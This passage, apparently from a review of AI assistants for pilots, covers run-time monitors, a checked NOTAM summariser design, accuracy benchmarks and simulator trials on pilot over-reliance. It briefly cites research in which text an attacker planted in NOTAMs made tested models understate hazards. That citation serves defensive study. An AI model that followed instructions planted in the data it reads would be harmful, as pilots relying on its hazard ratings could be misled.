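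ASTM's F3269 is the main standard for run-time monitors in aircraft. In its basic form, a switch hands control to a simpler backup when the monitored function leaves its limits. ASTM first wrote it for drones, where limits can be set on quantities such as altitude or distance from a boundary. Developers of a text assistant have to invent equivalent limits, such as a rule that every number in a sentence it writes must appear in the source notice. The backup is easy, since the assistant can show the original notice.

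The monitor also needs its own evidence. Agogino and colleagues include two NASA tools for building monitors, Ogma and Copilot (unrelated to Microsoft's assistant), and *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) covers proving that a monitor's code matches its specification. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) warns that subtle flaws can undermine a monitor's guarantees, and argues that certification would have to start accepting evidence gathered while a system runs. A log of every sentence the monitor blocked, with the reason, would be a good start.

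On-device models have a different weakness. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that small models answered inconsistently when researchers repeated multiple-choice questions. Setting the temperature to zero would hide this without improving the answers, so the maker should first test at a nonzero temperature.

Some developers restrict a model to low-risk work by having a person check all its output. The tool in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses reports to NASA to suggest hazards to safety analysts. Its developers class it as Level 1A, and an expert reviews each suggestion before it enters any certification document. Similarly, EASA says that tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all their output. This approach works better in an office than in a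 cockpit, where checking every line would take up the time the tool saved.

### A NOTAM summariser that accounts for every notice

Suppose 40 notices apply to the flight from Clermont County to Oshkosh. In this design, the language model only turns each notice into a sentence, and conventional software does everything else:

1. A program downloads the notices, numbers them and reads the parts with a fixed layout, such as the airport and the start and end times. It also decides which notices are in force. The model shouldn't do this, as the archived notices in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* illustrate: a model that knew the date could fairly have treated them as expired.
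2. A frozen model at temperature zero receives one notice at a time. It fills in a form with the subject, the runway or facility, any daily schedule in UTC, and a sentence in plain English without times.
3. The program compares the form with the parts it has read itself, and checks that every number in the sentence appears in the notice. If the notice contains a schedule word such as DLY, the form must have a schedule.
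4. The program converts the times to local time and adds them to the sentence. If any check fails, the pilot sees the original notice instead.
5. The program confirms that the sentences and originals add up to 40, and shows the total. It sorts the list by subject and time but hides nothing. Each sentence has its original beside it.

If the model leaves out the daily hours of the runway closure, the check in step 3 blocks the sentence. The program writes the times, so the model can't confuse UTC with local time in the sentence. A missing notice would make the count wrong.

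Suppose another notice reads "AD AP CLSD TO TRANSIENT ACFT", which closes the airport to aircraft not based there. The model writes, "The airport is closed to some aircraft." The sentence passes because the airport and subject are right and there are no numbers to check. But the notice applies to any visiting pilot, who could easily read on without realizing it. The maker could add a check for "transient" after finding this mistake, but couldn't list every such word in advance.

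Suppose, for illustration, that the model gets one notice in 100 wrong. The program can check for four-fifths of these errors and catches 95% of those, but it can't catch the rest, which are errors of meaning. Without the program, about a third of 40-notice briefings would contain at least one wrong sentence. With it, about 9% would. Perfect checks on numbers and schedules would reduce this only to about 8%, because most of the remaining errors are errors of meaning.

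Most of these errors would concern notices that don't affect the flight. If only one of the 40 is crucial, the pilot gets a wrong version of it about once in 420 flights, or once in 1,250 hours if each flight lasts three hours. That rate is just within the FAA's limit for a minor failure in a light single-engine aeroplane, but eight times the limit for a major one.

| Evidence | What the design provides | What is still missing |
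|---|---|---|
| Intended function | One stated task and no text box | Very little |
| Operational design domain | Official notices, one at a time | Limits on how the free text may be worded |
| Training data | Records of the maker's own test notices | The supplier's training data |
| Repeatable output | The same sentence every time on the same software and hardware | Nothing, but new wording is no easier to predict |
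| Explanation | The original beside each sentence | An engineer's account of why a sentence was wrong |
| Verification | Checks on the count, times and coded parts | Checks on meaning |
| Control of changes | Weights that only the maker can replace | New accuracy tests for each version |

The maker could develop the checking program as conventional software under DO-178C, and should keep it outside the AI/ML constituent because EASA doesn't allow assurance levels to be lowered inside the constituent. The maker should settle early in the project whether EASA would give credit for a checker outside that boundary.

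The FAA's question about why a reliable backup shouldn't be the main system also applies here. A program with a few hundred templates could turn the coded parts of most notices into plain sentences, such as "Runway 18/36 closed daily, 1 p.m. to 6 p.m.", without a generative model. A sensible first version would use templates wherever they work, use the model only for the remaining notices, and show the original text first for any airport closure or restriction.

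## Accuracy tests of language and speech models on aviation tasks

The error rate of one notice in 100 used above for the NOTAM summariser was only an illustration. Researchers have tested models on real notices, aviation knowledge questions, emergency checklists and recorded radio calls. The best language models get most answers right, but speech models do much worse on real radio calls. A maker needs to know the rate of errors that could hurt someone, but most test scores combine those errors with harmless ones.

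### Three kinds of error in one weather report

Suppose the Oshkosh METAR just before the pilot's planned arrival reads "KOSH 242053Z 18014G24KT 10SM OVC009 22/20 A2992". A correct reading gives 11 facts. At 2053 UTC on the 24th (3:53 p.m. local time), the wind at Oshkosh is from 180 degrees at 14 knots, gusting to 24. Visibility is 10 miles, the sky is overcast at 900 feet, the temperature is 22°C, the dew point is 20°C and the altimeter setting is 29.92.

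A summary can misread a fact, omit one, or invent something that the report doesn't contain. Here are four summaries with one error each:

| Error in the summary | Kind | Facts right, of 11 | Effect on the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 21°C | Misreading | 10 | None |
| Overcast at 9,000 feet | Misreading | 10 | Expects a legal VFR landing and meets cloud at 900 feet |
| No mention of gusts | Omission | 10 | Prepares to land in a steady 14-knot wind |
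| Adds "clearing by 5 p.m." | Invention | 11 | May set off expecting an improvement nobody forecast |

A test that counts correct facts penalizes a wrong ceiling and a wrong temperature equally. It also gives full marks to an answer that invents a clearing in the weather, because all 11 facts are right.

Average accuracy scores don't show a buyer which facts a model gets wrong. Suppose two models each summarise 1,000 METARs containing 11,000 facts in total, and each gets 11 facts wrong. Both score 99.9%. The first model's errors are all temperatures that are off by one degree, while the second model's are all low ceilings reported as high ones. If 50 of the 1,000 reports have a low ceiling, the second model gets 22% of those ceilings wrong.

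Retrieval, in which software fetches the official report and gives it to the model, helps most with invention, because the model can copy the wind instead of guessing it. It helps less with misreading, since the model still has to decode OVC009 as an overcast at 900 feet. It can cause omissions if the software fetches the hourly METAR but misses a special report issued ten minutes later, or passes on only 20 of 40 notices. If the software fetches nothing, the model may invent the missing information.

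### Weather reports and notices

No published test appears to score current language models on decoding a large set of METARs or TAFs, even though conventional software could mark most of the answers with little effort. Such software does skip some information. For example, the National Weather Service lists groups that its METAR decoder omits, including recent weather, low-level wind shear and the state of the runway, so a tester can mark those by hand. A language model's omissions may change from one report to the next, so nobody can write a similar list for it.

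TAFs would be harder to score because the right answer depends on the time of the flight. If the Oshkosh forecast includes "TEMPO 2421/2424 2SM TSRA", visibility may at times drop to two miles in thunderstorms and rain between 4 p.m. and 7 p.m. local time. A summary that gives only the main forecast for 4 p.m. would be mostly correct but leave out the thunderstorms, which are the reason not to go.

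The evidence on NOTAMs is better. Alex Brooker's *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* is mainly about text that an attacker plants in a notice, which made all seven models tested understate hazards more often. But Brooker also ran the same models on 40 clean, real FAA notices about closed runways and taxiways, broken navigation aids and lights, and construction work. Each prompt contained one of these and four notices for other airports. The model's green, yellow or red rating counted as understated if it fell below the minimum set by the notice's official code (red for a closed runway).

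Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen3.8-27B understated none of the 40 notices. GPT-6 Luna understated one, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, understated six. Understating a closure is the most dangerous error here, so the first five models did well. But by the 3/*n* rule, no errors in 40 notices rules out only error rates above about 7%. The task was also easier than a real briefing, in which the model may have to handle 40 notices for the same flight. The score covers only the colour, so a model could correctly rate a closed runway red and still give the wrong hours.

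When Brooker asked the models to list anything anomalous in 60 clean notices, 20 of them complicated, the two Claude models listed something for every one. Most entries were remarks about the data, such as incomplete coordinates. Pilots would soon ignore a warning that appears on every notice. When the instructions named the ordinary remarks that the model shouldn't flag, Opus 5.5 flagged none of the 60 notices, but Haiku 5.5 still flagged 34.

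Brooker also tested what happens when retrieval fails. In one group of made-up scenarios, nearly all the prompts contained no notice for the airport in question, so the model should have answered that it had no data. On the clean versions of these prompts, the open models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B called the airport normal 91% of the time, while four commercial models did so at most 1% of the time. This matters for assistants that run without an internet connection, because their makers are likely to choose small open models. A simple remedy is to have conventional software check whether any notices arrived and tell the pilot if none did.

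Extracting the full meaning of a notice is harder than grading its severity. *Knots* distinguishes between finding what a notice states explicitly and inferring what it means for operations. Finding "RWY 18/36 CLSD" is easier than determining which runways remain and whether the pilot can use them. *NOTAM-Evolve* tested this on 10,000 notices annotated by experts, and its training method raised accuracy by 30.4 percentage points over the original model, which must therefore have scored below 70%. Models newer than that 2025 test probably start higher, but the gain suggests that a maker shouldn't assume a general-purpose model can do this without further training.

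### Knowledge questions

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions. The best, GPT-5.5, got 82.7% right, up from roughly 75% for the best models of early 2025. In a small, informal quiz at a conference, aviation professionals scored about 95% on some of the same questions. The results date from June 2026 and don't include the newer models in the NOTAM test. Half the questions are about airport ground operations, such as where to put safety cones around a parked aircraft, so the score is only a rough guide to how well a model would answer a private pilot's questions.

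US regulations, which matter more to that pilot, were the hardest subject. Among the 31 models that Brooker and Hughes analysed in detail, the average model got 53% of the questions on US rules wrong, compared with 24% for international rules. Brooker and Hughes found two questions whose official answer was wrong, and after they corrected the answers, every model but one got both right. They suspect that a few other official answers are also wrong, so the true error rate on US rules is probably lower than 53%.

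A second set of questions is closer to a pilot's written examination. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, used Claude to write 1,200 questions from FAA manuals, US regulations and aircraft handbooks. Six models got between 74% and 89% right, above the 70% pass mark for the FAA's private pilot knowledge test. That pass mark is a low standard for an assistant, because a student can pass the test while getting most of the weather questions wrong, and must then satisfy an instructor and an examiner as well.

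The most dangerous error in this kind of test is a wrong rule that sounds right, such as a lower cloud minimum than the law requires. Multiple-choice questions reveal such errors only when the wrong rule is among the options. They can't measure how often a model invents or omits information, because it picks from a list instead of writing an answer.

### Emergency procedures

In their main test, Yuan and colleagues had models operate a simulated cockpit built from the handbooks of the Cessna 172S, a common training aircraft, and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The model reads instruments and sets switches while a human pilot is assumed to be flying the aircraft. The 73 tasks include restarting a failed engine, dealing with an electrical fire and extending stuck landing gear. An attempt fails if any required item ends up in the wrong state or if the model breaks one of the handbook's safety rules,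 even if it later corrects the mistake.

Twelve models attempted each task three times. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of attempts, but it succeeded all three times on only 53.4% of tasks. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came second with 59.4%, and the weakest model scored 12.3%.

The scoring is strict, and in two-thirds of all failed attempts the model achieved the critical result, such as a running engine, but left something else undone. GPT-5.6-sol broke a safety rule in under 3% of its attempts. The missed steps are still troubling because they were inconsistent. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half the steps missed in failed attempts were ones the same model had completed in another attempt at the same task. A pilot who saw an assistant do everything correctly twice on the ground would therefore learn little about whether it would do so again in the air.

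Yuan and colleagues read 557 failures by four of the models and found inconsistency in 54% of them. In 39%, the model gave a plausible reason for doing something that conflicted with the handbook. While restoring electrical power after a fire, one model left the standby battery off, reasoning that switching it off had been part of the fire procedure.

The most dangerous error was probably from Qwen3.7-max, which wrongly described an active electrical fire warning as "a latched warning from the event", meaning one left over from a fire that was already out. A pilot who believed this might open the cabin vents, which the Cessna handbook forbids until the fire is out.

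Better models made fewer careless omissions, but they improved much less on 20 tasks where general knowledge conflicts with the Cessna or Piper handbook for the particular aircraft. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on 40% of these tasks, compared with 80% of a comparison group.

Retrieval should help with this problem, but Yuan and colleagues gave the models no handbook text or checklists. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research tool that connects a language model to a flight simulator and retrieves text from FAA documents and manuals for the specific aircraft type. It was demonstrated in emergency scenarios. Running the 73 tasks with and without such retrieval would show how many handbook errors it removes. Retrieval might do less for inconsistency, since a model can skip a line of a checklist it has been given. Displaying the checklist unchanged would prevent such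 omissions.

Knowledge scores didn't predict which models would complete the procedures. A high score on a pilot's written exam is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant would handle an engine failure.

### Radio calls

Speech researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. It can be very low on clean recordings. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) cites a rate of 1.17% for an adapted version of OpenAI's Whisper on simulated air traffic control speech.

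Real radio transmissions are much harder to transcribe. Park and Yang (2026), in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, tested Whisper Large-v3, a 2023 model, on 145 transmissions from the tower frequency at Daytona Beach, an airport with a lot of flight training. Its word error rate was 66.8% without further training, 26.1% after training on 41 minutes of Daytona recordings, and 21.9% when computer-generated radio calls were added to the training data. When Park and Yang repeated the training five times from different random starting points, the computer-generated calls lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point on average and raised it slightly in two of the runs.

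Park and Yang also checked whether the transcripts preserved the information a pilot needs:

| Item | Real recordings only | With computer-generated calls added |
|---|---|---|
| Runway | 61 of 74 | 66 of 74 |
| Taxiway | 40 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Heading | 17 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Type of clearance | 30 of 49 | 30 of 49 |
| Full callsign | 79 of 133 | 76 of 133 |

The version with the lower word error rate lost slightly more callsigns and headings. The differences are small enough that they could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra training helped with either. Losing the callsign may be the most dangerous error, because pilots use it to know which instructions are for them. If a transcript shows "cleared to land" with a garbled callsign, a busy student could mistake another aircraft's clearance for their own.

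A single missing digit can change an instruction. In one of Park and Yang's examples, the controller says "turn left heading one five zero" and the transcript drops the "one". Only one of the six words is missing, but a pilot could read the heading as 050, which is 100 degrees from the one the controller gave.

These results may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Park and Yang split the recordings by transmission, so a controller's call could be in the training data and the pilot's reply in the test data. The model also learned local names. It transcribed Sheltair, a company that serves private aircraft at Daytona, as "shelter" until the computer-generated calls were added to its training data. Learning those names is unlikely to help at Oshkosh, where the names are different. Newer speech models may do better, and so may Archer's Zee, though Archer has published no error rate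 for it.

### From words to commands

The FAA has also concluded that the share of words a system recognises is not enough to evaluate voice control. In August 2026 it published a draft of advisory circular 20-175A, *Controls for Flightdeck Systems*, which covers installed controls, including systems that let a pilot tune a radio or change a display by speaking.

The FAA defines two measures. Recognition accuracy is the percentage of words the system recognises correctly, and is normally what manufacturers mean by "accuracy". Command success is the percentage of spoken commands that the system both recognises and carries out. In the FAA's example, a system recognises 93% of words but succeeds on only 65% of commands. The FAA doesn't explain the gap, but word errors alone could produce it. If each word independently has a 93% chance of being recognised correctly, a six-word command has a 0.93⁶,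 or about 65%, chance of being recognised in full, and longer commands have a lower chance.

The draft says that a system with low command success should control only less critical functions, since pilots don't have time to repeat themselves. Past helicopter projects could use speech only for functions that were not required or had little effect on safety. Manual control should always be available and should take precedence over speech. The pilot should be able to see at once whether the system has understood, and to correct it quickly. The FAA also wants systems to work in realistic cockpit noise, and warns that accents, stress and fatigue reduce accuracy. Ryan points out that the draft sets no minimum for command success and wouldn't affect equipment that is already approved.

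Comments closed on September 24. The FAA doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026, so the 2011 edition is still current. Like other advisory circulars, neither edition is binding.

The draft's distinction also applies to transcripts of controllers and to tablet apps, though the draft covers neither. For a transcript, the equivalent of command success would be the share of clearances in which the callsign, the instruction and every number are right. Skylar can turn a controller's words into a change of altitude after one swipe, so the controller is in effect speaking the command. Giving manual control precedence would matter there too, because a pilot who notices the wrong altitude has to be able to override it immediately.

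### Who marks the answers

Scoring errors are not limited to the wrong answers in the Pre-Flight key. Summaries and conversations have no single right wording, so researchers often use another language model to score them. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that write a controller's replies to pilots, and had both a model and people score some of the replies. Both gave a low score to a reply that gave taxi instructions to an aircraft still in the air. But the model gave another reply one point out of five, while the human gave it five.

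Automatic marking can also penalize cautious answers. Some of Brooker's made-up notices closed runways that didn't exist at the airport. GPT-6.2 Astra often noticed this and declined to rely on those notices. The models marking the answers accepted the notices as true, and one gave GPT-6.2 Astra a failing mark on 79% of the clean prompts with nonexistent runways. The problem disappeared on prompts with real runways.

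For NOTAM summaries, the best approach is probably to have pilots grade a sample and measure how often the automatic grader agrees with them, especially on dangerous errors.

### How far a test score reaches

A test score is good evidence of a model's typical accuracy on similar questions, and a reasonable way to choose between models if the gap is large enough. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5 on Pre-Flight, but that gap could easily be due to chance because the test has only 300 questions.

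Some scores also combine missed hazards with false warnings, which a pilot would want to keep separate. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) tested whether models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could spot hazards from radio calls and METARs at airports without a control tower. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of hazards a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, were typically above 0.85. For a single type of hazard, a model scores 0.85 if it misses 26% of cases but never gives a false warning, or if it finds every case but 26% of its warnings are false. The first model is far more dangerous for a pilot who has come to rely on it.

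These tests mostly miss rare cases. Brooker's 40 notices were of common types, and none resembled the closure to transient aircraft that the checks failed on in the summariser example. A tester would have to look for such notices deliberately.

The tests also avoid outdated data. Brooker gave every model the current time and changed the dates of old notices so that all were in force. Yuan and colleagues' simulated cockpit supplied fixed weather and notices that never went out of date. Both choices make the results fair and repeatable, but a pilot's app may receive a METAR that is two hours old or a notice that expired that morning. A maker could test how an assistant handles outdated data by mixing old reports with new ones and counting how often it mentions the age of the old ones.

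A test score also doesn't show how well a model answers questions that weren't on the test. Pilots will ask about their own aircraft, an unfamiliar airport or a combination of weather and notices that nobody thought to include. A model may score well on a public test partly because its training data included the questions or the manuals behind them. Brooker and Hughes are preparing a harder set of questions and keeping it private for this reason. A maker could do the same with its own customers' questions, provided it also keeps them out of the next round of training.

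## Trials with pilots in simulators and aircraft

An accuracy test measures only the assistant's accuracy, but a wrong ceiling is dangerous only if the pilot believes it. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong ceiling in one briefing in 100. If pilots catch nine in ten of these errors, one goes unnoticed in every 1,000 briefings. If they catch only two in ten, one goes unnoticed in every 125, which is worse than the one in 200 assumed earlier for pilots with no assistant.

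Regulators want evidence about the pilot and the assistant together. Ryan reports that EASA's proposed rules cover human factors as well as the model itself. The FAA gives credit for a pilot's check only if the pilot can be expected to make it.

### What researchers measure

Workload is the effort a pilot needs to meet the demands of a task. Researchers can estimate it from how well the pilot does a second task, from the pilot's own ratings, or from signals such as heart rate and brain activity. Ratings are the cheapest method. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes a scale that uses yes-or-no questions to guide the pilot to a rating. These ratings only rank workloads, so a drop from 14 to 12 may not be the same reduction in workload as a drop from 6 to 4. Lower workload isn't always better, because a pilot with too little to do may stop paying attention.

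Response time is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the pilot made a good decision. Situational awareness is what the pilot knows about the aircraft, the weather and the traffic, and researchers often test it by freezing the simulator and asking the pilot questions. Reliance is harder to study. Pilots can over-rely on the assistant by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by ignoring it when it is right. To measure error detection, researchers have to deliberately introduce errors into the assistant's output and count how many pilots notice. Few of the trials with pilots have done this.

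### MITRE's Digital Copilot

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, began work around 2015 on Digital Copilot, a prototype tablet assistant for pilots flying alone. It predates today's language models. One reason for the project was a comparison of turbine aircraft cited in Aviation Today's *Digital Copilot Aims to Reduce Single Pilot Workload* (2016). Aircraft certified for one pilot had about 3.4 times the accident rate and about 13 times the fatality rate of those requiring two. The second pilot may explain only part of the gap, since aircraft that need two pilots are often larger and flown by professional crews.

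The pilot talks to Digital Copilot and hears its answers. Asked whether the tower will be open on arrival, the app estimates the arrival time and looks up the tower's hours. It also works out the phase of flight, so it can offer a radio frequency before the pilot asks. Its alerts cover several common mistakes:

- taxiing towards a runway without clearance, or lining up with the wrong one
- departing from an altitude or taxi route that the pilot has read back to the controller
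- letting the aircraft roll slowly into a steep bank
- continuing towards a destination where the weather is getting worse

On the Oshkosh flight, the last of these would warn the pilot when the ceiling fell below 1,000 feet. The app leaves decisions to the pilot. It calls out the runway remaining during takeoff but doesn't say whether to stop, and it doesn't suggest where to divert. According to Avionics News (2023), it has no connection to the autopilot.

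AIN's *Digital Copilot Designed To Improve Single-Pilot Safety* (2016) describes early tests of the Digital Copilot app. Pilots flew twice in MITRE's simulators, which included air traffic control. On the first flight they got to know the app and commented on it, and the second tested whether it reduced their workload. The team also flew with the app on a mobile device mounted in a Cessna 172. At that point, the results didn't show a clear safety benefit from any particular feature.

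### From workload ratings to accident rates

Nobody could look up how Digital Copilot affects accidents, because pilots weren't using it. Burns, Bonaceto and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Safety Benefits of a Digital Copilot in General Aviation*, estimated the effect by adapting methods that engineers use for nuclear power stations:

1. They divided a flight into eight phases and listed 38 errors a pilot could make. They combined these with outside events, such as bad weather at the destination, into sequences that end in an accident.
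2. Four specialists graded each error for stress, complexity and time pressure. The team then set the basic error probabilities to fit the accident record for private flights under visual rules. The resulting model gives 767 pilot-related accidents a year, close to the 734 in the data.
3. They sent 26 general aviation pilots a description of Digital Copilot. The pilots rated the workload they would expect with and without it, on a scale from 0 to 20. For the 19 errors that the app could affect, the average expected drop was 2.2 points.
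4. They multiplied each of those error probabilities by e^(−0.56 × Δ*W*), where Δ*W* is the drop in workload. A drop of 2.2 points gives 0.29, or 71% fewer errors.

In the model, for example, 5% of flights have hazardous weather at the destination. The pilot fails to avoid it 0.12% of the time and, once in it, loses control 1.5% of the time. Multiplying the three gives about nine accidents per 10 million flights. Applying the pilots' ratings lowers the probability of failing to avoid the weather to 26% of its original value and the probability of losing control to 42%, which leaves about one accident per 10 million flights.

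Over all the sequences, the model predicts 40% fewer accidents and 66% fewer fatal accidents. The figures differ partly because pilots lose control on landing. This error contributes more to total accidents than any other in the model, and an app that only gives information can't prevent it, but the resulting accidents are rarely fatal.

These modelled benefits assume that every general aviation pilot uses the app. If only a fifth did, and they were typical pilots, total accidents would fall by about 8%. The 26 pilots also rated the app from a description, without having used it, which Burns and colleagues call the most significant limitation of their approach. With ratings from the lower quartile of the pilots instead of the average, the model predicts only 10% fewer accidents and 25% fewer fatal ones. With the upper quartile, the figures are 49% and 77%.

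Burns and colleagues used a formula to turn workload into a probability of error. They fitted it to six points derived from the specialists' grades, not to observed errors. If the app added one point of workload to a task, perhaps by talking at the wrong moment, the formula would raise the probability of error by 75%. The model also leaves out false alerts and cases where the app stays silent when it should alert a pilot who has stopped looking.

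In *An empirically benchmarked human reliability analysis of general aviation*, Burns and Bonaceto (2020) estimate a 20% reduction in accidents, half the other estimate. The basic error probabilities cover the same range in both papers, so the difference probably comes from how each represents the app. The model is useful for choosing which features to develop, but an application for approval should not present either percentage as a measured result.

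### The Stanford and Air Force trials

Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an AI assistant in a real aircraft. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes an iPad app that searches manuals and checklists when something goes wrong and returns guidance within seconds, so the pilot doesn't have to flip through the documents. The team worked on reducing invented answers before the flights.

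In a full-motion simulator at Stanford, the researchers staged rare and cascading failures that would be too dangerous to attempt in flight. Then 24 pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The team wanted to measure workload, decision-making and the ability to diagnose confusing failures. One of the test team's pilots said the flights also showed which information pilots trusted and what they asked next.

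The results were still under analysis in January 2026. The team planned a paper but doesn't appear to have published one by early December. It has built a new version of the assistant that can speak and interpret images.

The paper will need to explain the order of the flights, because if every pilot flew without the assistant first, practice alone could make the second flight look better. It should also report whether the assistant ever gave bad advice. Even if it had given bad advice to all 24 pilots and every one had noticed, the share of similar pilots who would miss it could still be as high as 12%, with 95% confidence.

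LeRAAT, an earlier tool from the same laboratory, has had a much smaller test. Schlichting and colleagues had three professional pilots fly a simulated Airbus A320 with a suspected fuel leak, and then with two failed hydraulic pumps on final approach. All three liked how LeRAAT compared nearby airports and wanted to speak to it instead of typing. Those who followed its instructions resolved the problem sooner, but three pilots are too few to generalize from. In March 2025 the team said it was conducting a quantitative study in general aviation, where it expected such tools to be most useful because pilots have less training. That study doesn't seem to have appeared either.

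### Better workload readings, more errors

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Middleton and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a trial in which eight licensed pilots, five of them recreational, worked through part of a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. A sensor on the forehead tracked blood oxygen in the brain, and software used the readings to classify the pilot's memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or in between. A small language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, then selected the form of help, which could be a pointing hand, speech, text or a mixture. Each pilot also did the task with help in a random form, and with only the checklist and error alerts.

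Compared with the checklist alone, the adaptive help doubled the odds that a pilot's working memory was in the best range. It made no difference to attention. Perception improved too, but the random help improved it more. Pilots made about a third fewer errors with the checklist alone than with the adaptive help. Wen and colleagues suggest the tips may have made pilots complacent. The abstract reports shorter completion times, but the difference was not statistically significant.

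The study is small, and only one of the eight pilots flew Black Hawks. The software also classified workload ten times a second from overlapping ten-second windows, so the strong statistical results for the brain readings may come from counting nearly identical readings many times. Even so, the study casts some doubt on MITRE's model, which assumes that easing a pilot's workload reduces errors, because workload moved into a better range while errors increased. A maker that submits only workload ratings could miss an increase in errors.

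European projects have also run trials for airline cockpits. In November 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) reported a simulator study of AIR-DA, an assistant that helps pilots follow controllers' instructions. The researchers measured workload, situational awareness and decisions, and asked the pilots how far they trusted the assistant. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reported that the team was still evaluating the data. DLR's *DARWIN*, a summary of another project, says that flight trials confirmed that a digital co-pilot can reduce workload and improve situational awareness, but it gives no figures.

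### FOR-DEC AI

Many airlines teach the FOR-DEC method for making decisions. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, and the dash is a pause to think before deciding. The Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial has built a cockpit assistant around this method. The assistant organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty. Ryan quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

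FOR-DEC AI's place among the ten finalists in EASA's competition is weak evidence of how well it works. EASA accepted only the first 50 entries and chose the finalists based on a questionnaire, and people at the conference voted on the medals.

Kairós Aeroespacial's undated brochure *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System* states that the company validated the system in "our A350 Full Flight Simulator", but gives no number of pilots, comparison or results. Another undated brochure, *A350 Full Flight Simulator Investment Opportunity*, is a proposal for investors to help buy and operate one or two such simulators. The company may have bought or borrowed a simulator between the two brochures, but a regulator would want to see the test report.

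The product is for airlines, and no known trial has tested it with private pilots. Its structure could suit a pilot flying alone, who has nobody to ask what they might have missed. The pause before the decision might be the hardest part to preserve, because it is tempting to skip when software fills in the facts, options and risks within seconds.

### When the advice leaves something out

The clearest evidence on over-reliance comes from *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 32 professional pilots from German airlines each flew a simulated A320 alone, with a tablet that compared airports for a diversion. The tool used a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a language model, but pilots would have found it just as hard to tell why it ranked an airport first.

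The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight. One group saw a table of airports with no AI. A second group saw the same table, plus up to three recommended airports when something went wrong. A third group had yellow and red highlights throughout the flight, marking possible problems at each airport, but no recommendations. The last group had the highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

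In the final scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, which looked sensible, but Hanover was filling up and the crews of every other flight bound for Hamburg would be considering it too. The tool did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots beforehand that it used only the information in the table.

| What the pilots saw | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
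|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Six times as many pilots chose Hanover with recommendations alone as with no AI. This difference is statistically significant on the test the researchers used, but the groups are so small that the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 39. The last column is a better measure of error detection, because two of the pilots with no AI avoided Hanover for other reasons. On that measure the difference is five pilots to two, which could be due to chance.

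Highlights also caused problems. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good choice. Pilots knew the runways were fine, and those who saw no highlights barely mentioned the wetness. But many who saw the red found it hard to ignore, and one said it made him look more at Hanover. A cockpit app that colours a harmless item red can therefore push a pilot towards a worse option, even if it doesn't recommend anything.

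In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic and the tool recommended Casablanca. Pilots consulted beforehand had said they would rather fly to Faro or back to Tenerife, so the researchers expected the pilots in the trial to disagree with the tool. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI. Without the group that had no AI, the result would have looked like severe over-reliance.

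The tool saved time in one case, an engine failure, where pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with no AI, and pilots with highlights about 99 seconds sooner. In the medical emergency, recommendations alone saved no time, because pilots had to check them. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having all the information in one place, which even the version with no AI provided.

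### Did sources or confidence help?

The pilots with recommendations could see the criteria behind them, and the raw weather reports and NOTAMs were on the same screen. None of this mentioned traffic, so reading all of it would not have exposed the problem. Showing sources can help pilots notice that an assistant has misread a report, but not that the sources omit a relevant factor. Seventeen pilots asked what the system took into account, while only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. A short list of what the assistant has not checked might therefore help more than an explanation.

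Research outside aviation is mixed. Zhang and colleagues review studies in which explanations made people, including experts, trust wrong advice more. Showing the model's confidence has worked better, but only when that confidence is accurate, and a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer. People also rely on advice more carefully when they must choose for themselves before seeing it, though they find this annoying. Several of the airline pilots still suggested this approach, and one compared it to a captain asking for the first officer's opinion before giving his own.

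IFALPA's *AI in Civil Aviation*, a December 2025 paper from the international federation of airline pilots and its European counterpart, recommends that an AI system present options and never a fixed outcome. The system should also show how it selected the options and how confident it is. The advice is reasonable, but Zhang's tool did much of this. It offered up to three options, showed its criteria and left the choice to the pilot, and six of eight pilots still took the top option.

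No published trial appears to measure how often pilots check an AI weather summary against the METAR beside it. Both the safety case for an installed summary and the advice to private pilots depend on pilots making that check.

### Would a private pilot do the same?

| Study | Pilots | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
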